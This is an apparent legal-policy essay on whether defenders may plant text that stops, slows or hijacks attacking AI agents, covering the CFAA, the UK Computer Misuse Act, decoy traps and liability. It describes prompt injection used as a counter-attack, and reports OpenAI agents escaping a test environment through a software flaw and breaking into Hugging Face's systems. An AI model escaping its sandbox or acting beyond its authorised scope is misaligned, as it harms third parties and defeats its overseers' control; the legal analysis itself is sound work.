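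Scholars also disagree about whether prompt injection in general is a crime. One argues in Lawfare that manipulating an AI system can violate the CFAA, though some manipulation may be protected speech or security research. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that gaps in the law leave indirect prompt injection uncovered.

If planting text for someone's email assistant is hacking, a court needs a reason to treat a company's decoy differently. The best one is probably that the intruder's agent had no permission to be in the company's systems. If planting text isn't hacking, defenders are safe, but when criminals do it, prosecutors would have to charge them with whatever the injection led to.

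### Wasting time and money

An agent exploring fake folders still functions, so a trap that wastes its time arguably does less "damage" than one that stops it. Causing the attacker extra cost is not by itself an offence under the CFAA. But if the defender violates the Act, anyone who suffers a loss as a result can sue, provided the case meets one of several conditions, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

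Model bills alone would rarely reach $5,000. In Tracebit's October test, the traps added about $16 to the average cost of a run with OpenAI's Astra, so it would take more than 300 runs to reach that amount. But the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing the harm also counts under the law, and it could be much larger.

The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells British prosecutors to consider section 3 of the Act for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with unsolicited traffic. A trap that returns thousands of folder names can also overload an agent, but only by answering the agent's own requests.

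The guidance also cites a case, *Zezev and Yarimaka*, that might matter for traps that use false information. The court held that making a computer record the wrong source for information impairs the reliability of its data. A false log entry could similarly make an agent record something untrue. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the defender knew the act was unauthorised, which would be difficult if the defender only put false information on its own server.

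A trap that makes the agent more expensive to run also raises an ethical problem if the attacker is using a stolen key or a hijacked cloud account, because it increases another victim's bill. Stopping the agent would save that victim money.

### Entering the operator's machine

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender who used Mantis to take over the agent's computer could gather intelligence, seize the machine or use it to reach the rest of the attacker's network. They tested the counter-attack only in isolated environments.

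Both laws prohibit using someone else's computer without permission, and neither makes an exception for victims of hacking, though both allow lawfully authorised police work. The CFAA can apply even if the operator's computer is abroad, and the British Act can apply to anyone who acts from Britain. For a first offence, the usual maximum sentence for unauthorised access is one year in the United States and two in Britain. Intentional damage or impairment can bring up to ten years in either country.

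A defender might argue that the attacker authorised the agent to run commands, so the agent could let the defender in. A slightly similar British case is *DPP v Bignell*, in which two police officers had a computer operator look up information for private use. The House of Lords later explained that, on one view of the facts, there was no unauthorised access because the computer operator was allowed to answer police officers' requests.

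But an attacker doesn't authorise an agent to take requests from its target, and the defender would also then use the operator's machine directly. Raghavan and colleagues warn that access may still be unauthorised under the CFAA if someone obtained permission by deception. Courts do not appear to have applied either point to an AI agent.

Even a defender who only wants to identify the attacker could break the law. Raghavan and colleagues say that an organisation can use canaries on its own network, but may violate the CFAA if a stolen canary keeps reporting from the thief's computer. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* quotes John Carlin, a national security lawyer, as saying such beacons are in a "grayer area". He thought a beacon that caused damage would look more like traditional hacking back.

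Publishing a counter-attack tool also carries legal risk in Britain. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer posted the program openly or gave it only to a vetted list of security professionals, and whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes.

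### The case for counter-attack

Supporters of private counter-attack often argue that the authorities can't protect everyone. Parker (2023) writes in *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work* that attackers have generally had the advantage online and that the US government is often unwilling or unable to defend private networks. Agents strengthen this argument, because an attack that takes less than three hours may be over before the police can respond. But text that stops an agent works just as fast as text that gives the defender access to its operator's computer, so the need for speed doesn't justify the more dangerous option.

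Striking back might also deter criminals, who would have to worry that any target could take over their machines, but the effect would probably be limited. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a careful attacker can isolate the machine that runs the agent, so that a defender who gets in can do little. Attackers who use other people's machines also have less to lose.

The best argument for striking back is that it could produce evidence even when the operator has not accidentally exposed a server. A defender who got into a server like exploit_agent's could find stolen data, warn other victims and perhaps identify the operator.

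There are safer ways to get some of these benefits. Raghavan and colleagues describe how Microsoft and Google have used court orders to take down criminals' servers and web domains, sometimes with the police. This is slower than a counter-attack, but a judge considers the evidence first. A law review article, *Delegating Hacking Back*, proposes that the US government give security clearances to designated contractors, who could then hack back. That would exclude careless amateurs, but even cleared contractors could misidentify the owner of a machine.

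### Whose machine is it?

Attackers often work from computers they have already broken into. The US Justice Department's computer crime manual warns companies that hacking back can damage an innocent party's system and "may be illegal, regardless of the motive". A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes this warning but calls the worry about innocent parties out of date and notes that "may be illegal" does not mean "is illegal".

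Recent attacks suggest the worry is still justified. In the credential theft that took under six hours, the agents worked from a hacked organisation's cloud account. A target that counter-attacked would have entered another victim's systems, and that victim could have sued under the CFAA.

The agent might also belong to a penetration tester with permission to attack. Many of the ARTEX consoles that Intezer counted belonged to researchers and red teams. A company's security staff might not know that another department had hired a tester. The tester's computer might also hold confidential reports about other clients.

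In July 2026, an intruding agent turned out to have no criminal operator. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after the disclosure.

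According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment when they found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and used it to get out. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. To Hugging Face, this must have looked much like an attack by criminals or a state. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

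Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without hacking back. If it had successfully used Mantis's counter-attack, it would probably have gained control of one of OpenAI's computers, or of another machine the agents were using, without knowing whose it was. Text that only stopped the agents would have protected Hugging Face and also helped OpenAI.

It is unclear whether a company is liable when its agent breaks into a system without being told to. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats this as an open question under the CFAA, and adds that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that such an agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorised scope. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

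A victim that hacks back could be easier to prosecute than the company whose agents attacked it. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, but a defender who installs a counter-attack intends to enter another person's computer.

Counter-attacks can also provoke retaliation. Raghavan and colleagues recall that when the FBI disrupted a Chinese hacking operation known as Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic. The hackers stopped when they realised they were attacking the FBI, but a private company could not expect the same restraint.

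### Harm to lawful agents

Planted text can also affect agents that are not attacking anyone. A search engine's agent might read it on a public page, or a researcher's agent might find it while examining a suspicious server. Alibaba Cloud's countermeasure reached a paying customer's agent, and in one of Ghifiardi's experiments a lawful agent used a decoy key and lost its access.

The possible harm depends on what the text is meant to do. A lawful agent that stops may leave a task unfinished, and one trapped in an endless series of folders may run up a bill. If the text gives a stranger access to the agent's computer, the owner has suffered a break-in.

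Defenders reply that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy. This is fairly convincing for a fake password deep inside a company's network, but much less so for text on a public website. Mantis is more selective, because it sends its text only after a visitor has exploited a fake service. Ordinary agents wouldn't exploit a service, but a penetration tester's agent would, and so might an AI developer's agent that had escaped from a test.

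Tracebit advises choosing subjects that don't affect the organisation's own models, but this doesn't protect other people's agents. A response that is easy to undo, such as Ghifiardi's temporary block, protects them better.

An organisation that automates its defensive responses remains responsible for them. Raghavan and colleagues describe a defensive agent that follows an attacker out of the network and acts against someone else's computers. The organisation could not escape liability on the grounds that no person chose that step.

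### What governments have said

In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". An article in Lawfare interpreted this as a proposal to give companies a larger role in offensive operations. Others speculated about "letters of marque", the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack their enemies.

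Officials rejected that reading within weeks. Thomas Lind, a White House cyber adviser, said involving companies "does not mean hack back", according to The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also said the government was not asking companies to conduct offensive operations. He wanted them to share what they could see of attackers' activity. Neither statement mentioned planted text, and the CFAA did not change.

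In 2017 Representative Tom Graves released a draft bill that would have allowed some defensive measures outside a company's own network, but it never became law.

Britain is planning a narrower reform. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for security researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Only about 300 people held the accreditation it would require. Entering an attacker's systems, even to investigate an attack, would remain a crime because the government feared that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover.

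One researcher who had already entered a criminal's network asked a senior police officer about the risk. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that companies can't rely on such an assurance to get insurance or instruct their staff.

The British plans would also require accredited researchers to carry out tests personally, so the defence might not cover a researcher who used an AI agent to do the scanning.
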